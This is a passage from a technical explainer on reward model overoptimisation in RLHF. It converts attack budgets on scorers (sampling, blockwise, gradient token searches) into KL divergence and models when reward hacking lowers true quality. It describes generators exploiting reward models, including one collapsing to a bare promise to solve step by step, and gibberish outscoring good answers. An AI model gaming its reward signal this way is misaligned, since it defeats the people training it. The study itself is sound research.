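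A KL penalty breaks this relationship by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so the generator eventually gains nothing by moving further. In Gao and colleagues' runs with larger penalties, KL levelled off while training continued. The gold score depended on the KL reached, not the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a generator with a large enough penalty could train for any number of steps without reaching its turning point.

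Generators can also rank differently by steps than by KL. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained generators to write stories, using a language model as a judge to choose the better of two stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings. With the same 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned in writing before it chose, the gold rating peaked at around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter generator and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Generators with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the recorded runs, which lasted about 460 steps.

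This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that generator size hardly affects the turning point, because that finding was about KL, not training steps. Gao and colleagues also report that their larger generator had moved less far in KL after the same number of steps. Since their generators peaked at almost the same KL, the larger one should have peaked at a later step than the smaller one, whereas the larger story writers peaked at earlier steps. The larger story writers might have moved through KL faster or found the judge's weaknesses at a lower KL. Raychev and colleagues decline to draw quantitative limits from their KL records, some of which an earlier analysis had smoothed, so their results can't show which happened.

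When comparing scorers, it is safest to record both training steps and KL divergence. A turning point measured in steps applies only to one generator with one set of training settings. A turning point measured in KL seems to transfer better between generators, but the evidence is Gao and colleagues' comparison of two generator sizes against two of their proxies.

### Comparing one optimiser with another

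Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to start lowering it. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy because it only chooses among answers sampled from it. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate.

Some of these changes have nothing to do with the score. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly!" and training happens to make the generator do so every time. If the rest of each answer stays the same, this adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, more than best-of-1,000 does, even if the opening affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A change that matters much more can add very little. If a generator goes from giving some terrible answer once in a million prompts to giving it once in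 a hundred, that adds about 0.08 nats. Gao and colleagues make both points in general terms and conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different algorithms.

OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL divergence. OpenAI also warns that "not all nats are equal", so this figure shouldn't be read as a safe limit for best-of-n. Best-of-n overoptimises at a lower KL than reinforcement learning does, so true quality would probably begin to fall at a much smaller n.

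KL doesn't measure quality even when the optimiser is fixed. In *CriticHack*, the training algorithm adjusted its learning rate so that every robot policy changed at a similar rate, whichever reward it was trained on. Several policies finished at nearly the same distance from the initial policy but with different results, so distance could not explain the differences. In the formulas above, two scorers with different values of a and b would also give different results at the same distance.

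Gao and colleagues suggest an alternative axis, the generator's proxy score, which best-of-n and reinforcement learning both optimise. When they plotted the gold score against it, the two methods' curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

The proxy score also has problems. Reward models use different scales, so a score of 2 from one may correspond to a score of 20 from another. Gao and colleagues made their proxies comparable by recentring and rescaling them, using the reference policy's average and a validation set with gold labels. They also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score. Two runs with the same gold score could therefore have different proxy scores if only one had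 a penalty, which makes KL the better axis for comparing them. They could not find a satisfactory formula for how the proxy score grows, so a turning point expressed as a proxy score is hard to convert into a forecast of when training will reach it.

### How many nats the training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their proxies as well as their size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. More data gave higher gold scores, but a and b followed less tidy trends than they did with size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposes a rule for data. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons and the generator may move K nats, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

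√(min{log M, K})

The theory treats optimisation as choosing the highest-scoring response from a pool. Each response has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a prompt with probability p. The best of n such draws averages about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of about log n nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise the gold score by at most σ√(2K). This matches the early part of the curves Gao and colleagues measured, where the gold score rises roughly with √K.

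The limit on data has a similar origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The proxy has no information about any others, so even perfect use of the data amounts to choosing the best of about 2pM responses. The gain is then at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), and the lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which every pair within a small set of responses is compared, which gives the set's full ranking. For large budgets, the gain in that case is within a factor of √2 of this limit.

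Their experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold score, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n up to that number, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also simulated an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without training a generator, by giving each of the same answers a weight that increased exponentially with its proxy score.

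For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold gain at any n, then fitted a straight line to these peaks against √(log M). The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were always correct, and 95% to 96% when random noise changed about a third of them. Lines based on M or √M fitted much worse, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The data therefore strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but are weaker evidence for the square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

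The fits also cover only the height of the peak. That height is the same whether the gold score falls afterwards or stays level, so a good fit doesn't show how overoptimisation proceeds or at what KL it begins.

In the theory, the gold score can level off but not fall. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons, so responses that no comparison mentions all get the average score. Any policy's expected gold score then equals its expected proxy score, so one can't fall while the other rises. Real reward models instead extrapolate from the responses they have seen, and sometimes give very high scores to responses unlike any in their training data.

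Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). They say that a smaller budget misses possible improvements and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The theory supports the warning about small budgets, but a larger budget does no harm in the model, so the warning about large ones rests on earlier experiments such as those by Gao and colleagues.

The rule also doesn't give a number of nats for a particular scorer, because nobody has measured p, which stands for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. With 300,000 comparisons, log(2pM) is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 8.7 nats if p is 0.01. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 more nats, and perhaps only half that, because the construction in the proof fully ranks only about √(2M) responses. For best-of-n, 2.3 more nats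 means sampling ten times as many answers per prompt.

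## Can an attack budget be converted into an optimisation budget?

An attack budget can be converted into an optimisation budget if the attacker only draws answers from the reference policy. The number of queries is then the n in best-of-n sampling, which converts into nats of KL divergence. If the attacker follows gradients or edits existing answers, the number of iterations or edits does not convert. But the attacker's final output still has a KL divergence from the reference policy, which anyone who can run that policy can calculate.

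### When the attacker only samples

Suppose an attacker samples 1,000 answers to a prompt from the reference policy, queries the scorer once for each, and keeps the highest-scoring answer. This is best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of queries per prompt, so the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats.

The conversion only works if the attacker samples from the policy that training starts from, with the same sampling settings. An attacker who uses a different model can still count queries, but the divergence then includes every difference between the two models, which could easily exceed 5.9 nats.

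Many attackers stop at the first success instead of using a fixed budget. Let p be the probability that an answer sampled from the reference policy is a failure, meaning a bad answer that outscores a good one. Sampling until a failure appears takes 1/p queries on average. The resulting answers follow the reference policy conditioned on failure, so their KL divergence from it is −log p, or 6.9 nats if one answer in 1,000 is a failure. No policy that fails every time can have a lower KL divergence, because changing the relative probabilities of the failures would increase it.

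Best-of-1,000 has a lower KL than this partly because it doesn't always return a failure. The chance that 1,000 draws include at least one such failure is 63%, and best-of-n returns the failure only if it has the top score.

Converting an average success rate gives the wrong answer when the rate varies between prompts. If p is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, a policy that succeeds on every prompt has a KL of 2.3 nats on the first half and 6.9 on the second, an average of 4.6. An evaluator who knew only that 5% of single draws succeed would calculate 3.0 nats.

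Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely. Under best-of-1,000, for example, an answer with a probability of one in a billion can't rise above one in a million. The limit follows from a result in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, which calculates best-of-n's Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL. The most severe member of the family depends only on the largest proportional increase in any answer's probability, and for best-of-n it equals log n.

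An attacker who samples in stages can get much further with the same number of queries. Suppose the attacker builds an answer in ten blocks, each time sampling 256 continuations from the reference policy and keeping the one that gives the partial answer the highest score. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to this blockwise method. KL divergences add up over successive choices, so b candidates per block give at most

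KL ≤ number of blocks × (log b − (b − 1)/b)

Here that is 45 nats for 2,560 queries. Plain best-of-n on complete answers gives at most 6.8 nats for the same number of queries, and would need about 10²⁰ answers to reach 45. The blockwise attacker gets more nats per query because each choice builds on the previous ones, as each training step does in reinforcement learning.

### The cost of a single output

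A gradient attack usually ends with one particular output, y. Suppose training led a generator to give y every time. The average in the definition of KL would then have a single term, log[1/π_ref(y)], so

KL = −log π_ref(y)

This quantity is the output's surprisal. A language model writes one token at a time, so an output's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, each calculated given the tokens before it. Computing it takes only one pass of the reference policy over the finished output.

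If each token in a 100-token string is as unlikely as a uniform draw from a vocabulary of 50,000, it contributes log 50,000, or 10.82 nats, and the whole string comes to about 1,082 nats. An attacker who sampled from the reference policy would need around 10⁴⁷⁰ answers for a good chance of seeing this string, so no feasible best-of-n could find it. A gradient attack can reach it because the attacker writes the tokens directly instead of sampling them from the reference policy. Tiwari and colleagues' attack on mathematical scorers optimised strings of up to 100 tokens in 1,000 iterations.

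In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran 1,000 iterations of a gradient-guided token search against Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, with a context of 133 tokens. The best input they found had a surprisal of 1,340 nats under Llama 2-chat, an openly available chatbot, or about 10 nats per token, which is close to what random tokens would give.

Surprisal depends on which output the attacker found, and the length of the search is a poor guide to it, so 1,000 iterations can't be equated with 1,340 nats. An attack that starts from random tokens has a surprisal of about that size before its first iteration, and an attack restricted to fluent sentences could run for 10,000 iterations without coming near it.

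Surprisal can also overstate how hard an exploit is for a generator to produce, because the generator may not need to reproduce the exact string. If only 20 of the 100 tokens matter and the generator can fill the other positions with ordinary text, the surprisal is nearer 216 nats. If many strings work equally well, their combined probability is the relevant one. A million equally unlikely strings would lower the surprisal by log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Optimised tokens can also be common ones. On the smallest scorer that Tiwari and colleagues attacked, the strings typically consisted of formatting tokens and connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which a model writing mathematics produces often. Their surprisal was probably well below the figure for uniform draws.

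Some exploits are very cheap. In the training run described earlier, the generator collapsed to a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The sentence itself is an ordinary opening, and the unusual part is stopping there. If the reference policy opened this way once in 1,000 answers and then stopped once in 10,000 of those, the complete output would have a surprisal of 16 nats. (These probabilities are invented, but the real surprisal is surely far below 1,082.)

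When developers train with a KL penalty of β points per nat, they can convert surprisal into a score. Always giving y is better than staying at the reference policy only if

score of y − average score of the reference policy > β × surprisal of y

With β at 0.05, the 1,082-nat string would need to score more than 54 points above the average to outweigh its penalty. The input Kwa and colleagues found scored only about two points above Llama 2-chat's usual answers, so β would have to be below about 0.002. Even then, training might find an ordinary answer with a similar score and a much smaller penalty.

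Without a penalty, surprisal still measures how far the generator would have to move, but not whether training would move it that far. At the start of training, the generator has essentially no chance of writing the 1,082-nat string. It could learn to write it only through a series of intermediate outputs, each likely enough to appear in a batch and scored highly enough for training to reinforce it.

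### Why the number of possible edits is not a KL

Perturbation size seems to offer another route into nats, because an evaluator can count the texts the attacker may choose from. With exactly k edits to a text of L tokens and a vocabulary of V, there are C(L, k) ways to choose the positions and V − 1 replacements for each. The logarithm of the number of texts is

log C(L, k) + k · log(V − 1)

An attacker who can make up to ten token replacements in a 200-token text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 2 × 10⁶³ texts to choose from. The natural logarithm of that number is about 146 nats, of which 37.7 come from the choice of positions and 108.2 from the choice of replacements. Texts with fewer than ten edits add almost nothing to this total.

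These 146 nats measure the size of a search space. They would equal a KL divergence only if the reference policy were equally likely to produce every text in that space and the optimised generator always produced the same one. Real reference policies give some texts far more probability than others. Ten swaps between near-synonyms might raise an answer's surprisal by only a few nats, and swapping a strange word for a common one would lower it. Ten random tokens in the middle of a fluent sentence could add more than 100 nats, partly because they also make the following words harder to predict.

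An evaluator can still learn something about typical edits from the count. Probabilities sum to one, so at most e¹⁰⁰ outputs can have a surprisal below 100 nats. Even if all of these were within ten edits of the original, they would make up only about one in 10²⁰ of the texts in that range. A text chosen at random from that range would therefore almost certainly have a surprisal above 100 nats. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who accepts only fluent text will stay among the few texts below 100 nats.

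Distances can be converted to nats for images and other continuous outputs if the generator adds normally distributed noise of fixed size σ to each pixel. The formula is the one given earlier for robot policies, squared distance divided by 2σ². For a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.03 takes 46 nats if σ is 0.1 and 5 nats if σ is 0.3. An evaluator therefore needs to know σ as well as the size of the ball.

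### A small average can hide an extreme output

So far the generator has given the exploit every time. Suppose instead that it behaves like the reference policy in 99% of cases and gives the 1,082-nat string in the other 1%. KL divergence is convex, which means that a mixture of two policies can't have a higher KL than the weighted average of their KLs. The reference policy's KL from itself is zero, so

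KL ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,082 ≈ 11 nats

The exact figure is 10.8 nats, close to the 10 nats at which OpenAI typically saw reinforcement learning begin to lower quality. If the generator gives the string only one time in 1,000, the KL is about 1 nat. The same arithmetic applies if the generator always gives the string on 1% of prompts and behaves normally on the rest, because researchers average KL over prompts.

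A generator with a KL of 11 nats may therefore still produce outputs that the reference policy would not plausibly have written. Best-of-n with the same KL is much more limited, since it can make the string at most n times as likely, and n would be around 160,000. This is one reason for Gao and colleagues' warning against comparing optimisers by KL.

By the same bound, a generator with a KL of K nats can produce an output of surprisal S with probability at most (K + 0.69)/S. With a KL of 10 nats, the 1,082-nat string can appear in up to just under 1% of answers. A KL limit therefore restricts how often a generator can use a high-surprisal exploit, but it doesn't rule the exploit out.

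Whether training would favour such a mixture depends on how extreme the scores are. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a policy giving their best attack input 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL, a policy could instead give only the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama 2-chat's own answers, which they conclude would raise the reward far more. Training with a limit on KL would therefore be unlikely to favour the attack input.

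They also prove that this can change if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the share of outputs scoring above a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t rises. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. They prove this by moving a small amount of probability, roughly proportional to 1/t, onto outputs that score above t. These outputs are rare, but their scores are large enough to keep the average high.

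For example, suppose the share of outputs above t is 1/t³ and a policy raises it to 1/t. The average score goes up by about 1.5 whatever the threshold. The KL is 0.08 nats at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. If the share above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to 1/t would increase the average by about 1, and the KL would be close to 1 nat at both thresholds. Kwa and colleagues prove that with lighter tails like this, the average score can rise only a little when the KL is small.

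The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chatbot were roughly normally distributed. Because random samples contain very few extreme values, the researchers also ran the gradient search, but they acknowledge that a stronger search might still find much higher scores. The result also covers only two reward models, both from 2024 or earlier. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found for a newer reward model outscored good answers by a far wider margin.

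### Counting scorer calls

Attacks and training both require calls to the scorer, so an evaluator could compare them on that basis. In training, the total is

scorer calls = steps × prompts per step × answers per prompt

Zhang and colleagues trained their attack model with reinforcement learning, so their settings give an example of a training run. Each step used 64 prompts with 8 answers each, or 512 calls. The attack by Tamber and colleagues can make 131,072 calls for a single response. At the full budget, attacking one response takes as many calls as 256 training steps, and attacking 100 responses could take as many calls as 25,600 steps.

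Best-of-n experiments can require as many calls as attacks. The largest selection in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. This required about a million calls, the same as attacking eight responses at the full budget.

An attack and an optimisation run with the same total number of calls can differ greatly in calls per prompt. Zhang and colleagues had 10,000 training prompts, so 131,072 calls would come to about 13 per prompt. The attacker in Tamber and colleagues' experiment can make all 131,072 calls on one response, which is 10,000 times as many per prompt.

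The fairer comparison depends on whether one exploit works on many prompts. In training, every update changes the same weights, so a trick that earns a high score on one prompt becomes more likely on others. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the scorer. Over 131,072 calls, the generator would produce about 13 such answers even if training did not encourage them. If the same trick works on every prompt, all 13 answers reinforce it, and it soon becomes more common on every prompt. If each prompt needs its own trick, each answer reinforces a different one, and training may return to that prompt only once or twice.

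Most attacks, including the one by Tamber and colleagues, restart from scratch on each input, so nothing learned about the scorer from one response carries over to the next. This makes their attack good at finding weaknesses specific to one answer, many of which a generator in training would probably never find. It also wastes effort rediscovering weaknesses that many answers share.

An attacker can avoid this by searching for a universal exploit. Tiwari and colleagues optimised one string on eight flawed solutions together and tested it on eight others. If each of the 1,000 iterations scored all eight solutions, the search took 8,000 scorings, compared with up to a million for eight separate attacks at Tamber and colleagues' full budget. Using the finished string on another solution requires no further search. Zhang and colleagues' attack also transferred to prompts outside its training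 set. Such attacks resemble training more closely, and total calls are the more sensible basis for comparison in their case.

Even so, the calls are not interchangeable. Tiwari and colleagues' search used the scorer's gradient, so its 8,000 scorings could achieve more than 8,000 calls in reinforcement learning, which normally uses only scores. An evaluator also needs to know how the optimiser used its calls to convert their number into nats. Independent draws on one prompt can reach at most 10.8 nats with 131,072 calls, but an attack that keeps editing its best candidate can go hundreds of nats further with the same number.

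The table gives the conversions, with S for the surprisal of the output that the attacker found.

| Attack unit | Optimisation unit | Conversion | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per prompt | Best-of-n | n = queries | The attacker draws independently from the reference policy and keeps the top scorer |
| Queries per prompt | KL | At most log n − (n − 1)/n | As above; nearly exact if answers rarely repeat |
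| Failure probability per draw, p | KL | −log p, averaged over prompts | The generator always fails and keeps the reference policy's proportions among failures |
| Queries in blocks of b candidates | KL | At most blocks × (log b − (b − 1)/b) | The reference policy writes every candidate block |
| Gradient iterations | KL | None from the count; S from the output | The generator always gives that output |
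| Gradient iterations | KL, with the output given a share α of the time | None from the count; at most α × S from the output | The generator otherwise matches the reference policy |
| Number of edits | KL | None; the count gives the size of the search space | It would be a KL only if the reference policy chose uniformly among the possible texts |
| Distance moved in a continuous output | KL | Squared distance ÷ 2σ² | The generator adds independent normal noise of fixed size σ |
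| Total queries | Training steps | Queries ÷ (prompts × answers per step) | Equal numbers of scorer calls, which need not mean equal progress |
| Gradient iterations | Training steps | None | — |

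## Could an attack-success curve predict the turning point in principle?

An attack-success curve can rank scorers correctly if their failures do equal damage and selecting on their ordinary scores is equally useful. It can't locate the turning point without measurements of that damage and usefulness. Best-of-n is the simplest illustration, because an attacker's queries convert directly into n if the attacker samples from the reference policy.

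### A scorer with rare exploits

Suppose a share p of the reference policy's outputs are exploits, which always get a higher proxy score than any other output. Their gold score is −B, on a scale where ordinary outputs average 0. If none of the n draws is an exploit, selection works as intended, and the chosen output has an average gold score of g(n), which rises with n. The chance of drawing no exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the overall average is

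R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ · g(n) − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · B

The part in square brackets is the attack-success curve. Setting the slope of R to zero gives the turning point:

g′(n) = −log(1 − p) · (g(n) + B)

When p is small, the right-hand side is close to p(g(n) + B). This is the chance that one more draw is an exploit, multiplied by the damage if it is, because the exploit replaces an output that scores g(n) with one that scores −B. The left-hand side is the gain from one more draw when no exploit turns up. The gold score peaks when the two sides are equal.

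For example, let p be 0.001 and B be 2, and let g(n) be 0.7 times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Selection gives this g(n) if ordinary outputs have normally distributed proxy and gold scores with a correlation of 0.7 and a gold-score standard deviation of 1.

| n | Attack success | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 70 | 7% | 1.42 |
| 200 | 18% | 1.21 |
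| 693 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.43 |

The gold score peaks at about n = 70, when the attack has succeeded on only 7% of inputs. By the time it succeeds on half of them, the gold score has lost almost all of its improvement. An evaluator who reports only the final success rate, or the budget needed to reach 50%, therefore leaves out the early part of the curve, which matters most for locating the peak.

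In the next table, p stays at 0.001 and only the gold score of the exploits changes, so the attack-success curve is the same in every row.

| Gold score of exploits | Turning point (n) | KL there | Attack success there | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 26 | 2.3 nats | 3% | 1.10 |
| −2 | 70 | 3.3 nats | 7% | 1.42 |
| 0 | 130 | 3.9 nats | 12% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 240 | 4.5 nats | 21% | 1.76 |

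The turning point varies by a factor of nine and does not occur at a fixed level of attack success. Exploits that are better than the average output still eventually lower the gold score, because they displace even better outputs.

If B and g(n) are the same for every scorer, the attack-success curve correctly predicts the order in which scorers reach their turning points. As n grows, each extra draw gains less and an exploit does more damage, so a scorer with a larger p must reach its turning point sooner. With B = 2, making exploits ten times as rare moves the turning point from 70 to a little over 500, an increase of only about sevenfold. So even under these assumptions, the evaluator can't scale one scorer's turning point by the ratio of attack budgets to get another's.

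When exploits differ in how much damage they do, the scorer that is harder to attack can reach its turning point first. Suppose one scorer has harmless exploits (B = 0) with p = 0.001, and another has exploits half as common but with a gold score of −10. An attacker needs 693 draws to reach 50% success against the first and 1,386 against the second. But the second reaches its turning point at about n = 48, compared with 130 for the first.

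The turning point also depends on the value of ordinary selection. If the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.35 while B stays at 2, the turning point drops from 70 to about 49, because the gains that offset the exploits are smaller. The spread of exploits across prompts matters as well. If a tenth of prompts have p = 0.01 and the rest have no exploits, the average p is still 0.001, but with B = 2 the average gold score never falls.

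An evaluator could measure the missing quantities. Gold-scoring the exploits an attack finds would give an estimate of B, and a small best-of-n experiment with gold scores would give g(n) at small n. The equation would then forecast the turning point, if g(n) kept its shape at larger n. But this needs gold scores as well as an attack, and p has to be the probability under the reference policy, which a gradient attack doesn't measure.

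### When the errors are only noise

Without exploits, the toy model becomes one that Gao and colleagues analyse. In it, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score of an output with a given proxy score is

average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

Selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, so the proxy score overstates the improvement. If the gold variance is 1, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a noise variance of 1.04, and each extra point of proxy score brings 0.49 points of gold score. Best-of-10 raises the proxy score by 2.20 and the gold score by 1.08, while best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.63 and 2.27. The gap between the two scores roughly doubles, but the gold score keeps rising and would never start to fall.

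In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score did fall after first rising. They conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or, more likely in their view, the proxy fails on outputs unlike its training data.

An attack could easily make a noise-only scorer look terrible. Suppose an attacker samples outputs and succeeds when one has below-average quality but a proxy score above 1, the score an accurate scorer would give an output one standard deviation better than average. With the noise above, about 3.0% of draws qualify, so the attack reaches 50% success after 23 draws. Adding exploits with p = 0.001 raises the rate to 3.1% per draw, and the attack then reaches 50% after 22. The two curves are almost identical, but with B = 2 only the scorer with exploits has a turning point, at n = 70.

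The choice of success test therefore matters a great deal, because a test with a low bar mostly counts ordinary mistakes, which slow improvement without reversing it. To pick out the exploits in this example, the test would have to count only bad outputs that outscore nearly everything else the generator writes.

### When large errors are common

Noise alone can produce a turning point if large errors are common enough. Kwa and colleagues also treat the proxy score as the gold score plus an error, and they consider keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of the gold score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold score of the selected outputs returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once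 it becomes a target.

Suppose gold scores have a standard normal distribution and the share of errors larger than t is 1/t³. About one output in 1,000 has an error above 10, but only about one in 10²³ has a gold score above 10. Almost every output with a proxy score above 10 therefore scores that high because of a large error, and the average gold score of these outputs is only about 0.3. For outputs with proxy scores above 100, the average is about 0.03. If the errors were also standard normal, outputs with proxy scores above 10 would be far rarer but have an average gold score of about 5.1.

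The heavy-tailed case is close to the toy model with B = 0. The winning outputs are no worse than average, but they displace better ones, so the benefit of selection disappears.

Kwa and colleagues prove a much more reassuring result for light tails. If the gold score and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold score has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches an arbitrarily high gold score as the penalty shrinks. The shape of the error's tail could therefore determine whether a turning point exists, and an attack might help reveal that shape.

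This is why they ran the adversarial search described earlier, which measured how large the scores became rather than how often the attack succeeded. It found a small gain, about two points for a very improbable sequence, which gives no sign of a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues' sampling tests also mostly suggested light tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with Starling and with a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, because one extreme value could have indicated a heavy tail. They gave more weight to Starling's scores for the chatbot's answers, which were light-tailed, because a chatbot is a more realistic reference policy than a source of random tokens.

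These tests measure the tail of the proxy score, but the theorems depend on the tail of the error. A light-tailed proxy score could in principle include heavy-tailed errors that cancel out, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

But if reward models have light-tailed errors, it is puzzling that Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so outputs with large errors tend to be bad. They also say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

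They give an example of how dependence can undo the guarantee. Gold scores follow a standard normal distribution. Outputs with gold scores between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. Outputs with a proxy score above 1 have an average gold score of about 0.74, but for those above 3 the average is only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre outputs with lucky errors. At still higher thresholds the average climbs slowly towards 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but outputs near the top of the mediocre range need the least luck, so they dominate at very high scores.)

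A light-tailed scorer can therefore still have a turning point, and so can the toy scorer, whose exploits only need to score slightly higher than other outputs. Kwa and colleagues suggest that capping or compressing scores can prevent catastrophic Goodhart in some cases. In reinforcement learning, this limits the reward a generator can earn from one extreme output. Compression has no effect on best-of-n if the scores keep the same order, because best-of-n still chooses the same outputs.

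### If developers keep updating the scorer

All of these models hold the scorer fixed while optimisation increases. In practice, developers often collect new human judgements during training and use them to update the reward model. In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether a scorer's weakness to strong attacks still matters when it is updated in this way.

The question began with *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The post argues that any learned model that supplies a training signal is at high risk of exploitation, because training partly rewards exploiting it. Human corrections can help, but the model being trained may find new exploits faster than people can correct them. The post adds that even reward models updated during training have given high scores to gibberish, which is why developers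 need a KL penalty.

The post also argues that finding exploits may take little optimisation. Its main example is KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. An adversary that started from random play learned to beat KataGo decisively in 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version hardened against such attacks. However, KataGo is a player rather than a scorer, and the adversary trained against a fixed opponent. The example shows how fast an exploit can appear when nobody repairs the target, which is not quite the question in dispute.

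In the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a critic objected that RLHF only needs a scorer that is right, on average, about the current generator's outputs, not one that withstands every attack. On this view, each round of human feedback makes a little more optimisation safe, and the next round fixes whatever flaws the generator has begun to exploit. A vulnerable scorer then mainly means that developers need more human labels. The critic thought this acceptable, since RLHF was already working commercially and larger models seemed to need fewer labels.

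A defender of the post partly accepted this but thought that if people had to label most exploits individually, the number of labels might grow exponentially instead of linearly, and the reward model would save hardly any human effort. The defender also pointed out that models were still vulnerable after deliberate training against adversarial examples, and saw no reason why the accidental version in RLHF would work better.

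The toy model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a developer applies best-of-10, trains the generator to reproduce the selected outputs, and then repeats both steps. With p = 0.001 and B = 2, the first round raises the gold score to 1.05 and stays well short of the turning point. If the developer then repairs the scorer, the second round needs to add only 0.37 to match the best gold score achievable with the original scorer at any n.

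If the repair fails, the exploits' share of outputs rises from 0.1% to 1% after one round of best-of-10, 9.5% after two and 63% after three, because three rounds favour exploits as strongly as one round of best-of-1,000. Limiting the pressure between updates therefore helps only if the updates remove exploits faster than selection spreads them.

Whether retraining on labelled outputs fixes the scorer depends on how the exploits are related. After the first round, 1,000 labelled outputs would include about ten exploits. If all exploits use the same trick, ten examples may be enough to teach the scorer to reject it. If they use 1,000 unrelated tricks in equal proportions, ten examples cover at most 1% of them. The original attack-success curve is the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to retrain the scorer on some of the exploits and attack it again to tell them apart.

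The critic said explicitly that the argument also requires humans, unlike the scorer, to resist the generator's attempts to fool them. If an exploit fools the labellers too, their labels will reinforce it, however often the developer updates the scorer.

Gao and colleagues had already worked out how much updates might help under favourable assumptions. They divide a run into k rounds with a new reward model in each, and assume that every round follows their fitted law for reinforcement learning with the same constants. They also assume that d, the square root of KL, adds up across rounds. The final gold score is then higher by

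b · d · log k

With the made-up constants used earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single scorer's gold score peaks at 1.36. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 3.24. Each round could also go as far as a single scorer's turning point, so the total distance could be four times as great. These gains depend on each new reward model being as good a guide to the current generator as the first was to the reference policy. Much of the disagreement between the critic and the defender was about this condition. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short, and warn that their laws may not hold for a generator that can deliberately manipulate its scorer.

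A later paper, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), gives some support to both sides. It repeatedly retrained reward models and re-optimised generators on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark for learning from feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, much as the critic would expect. But the improvements also shrank from round to round, which the formula with constant a and b doesn't allow for.

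The result also depended on where each round started. Restarting from the original generator was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go, while generators started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The FAR.AI post had similarly proposed returning the generator to an earlier checkpoint after updating the scorer, so that it doesn't keep behaviour learned from exploits. The experiment suggests that this precaution is worthwhile, because a generator that has already exploited the scorer may not recover when the scorer is repaired.

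## What happened when process reward models were both attacked and trained against?

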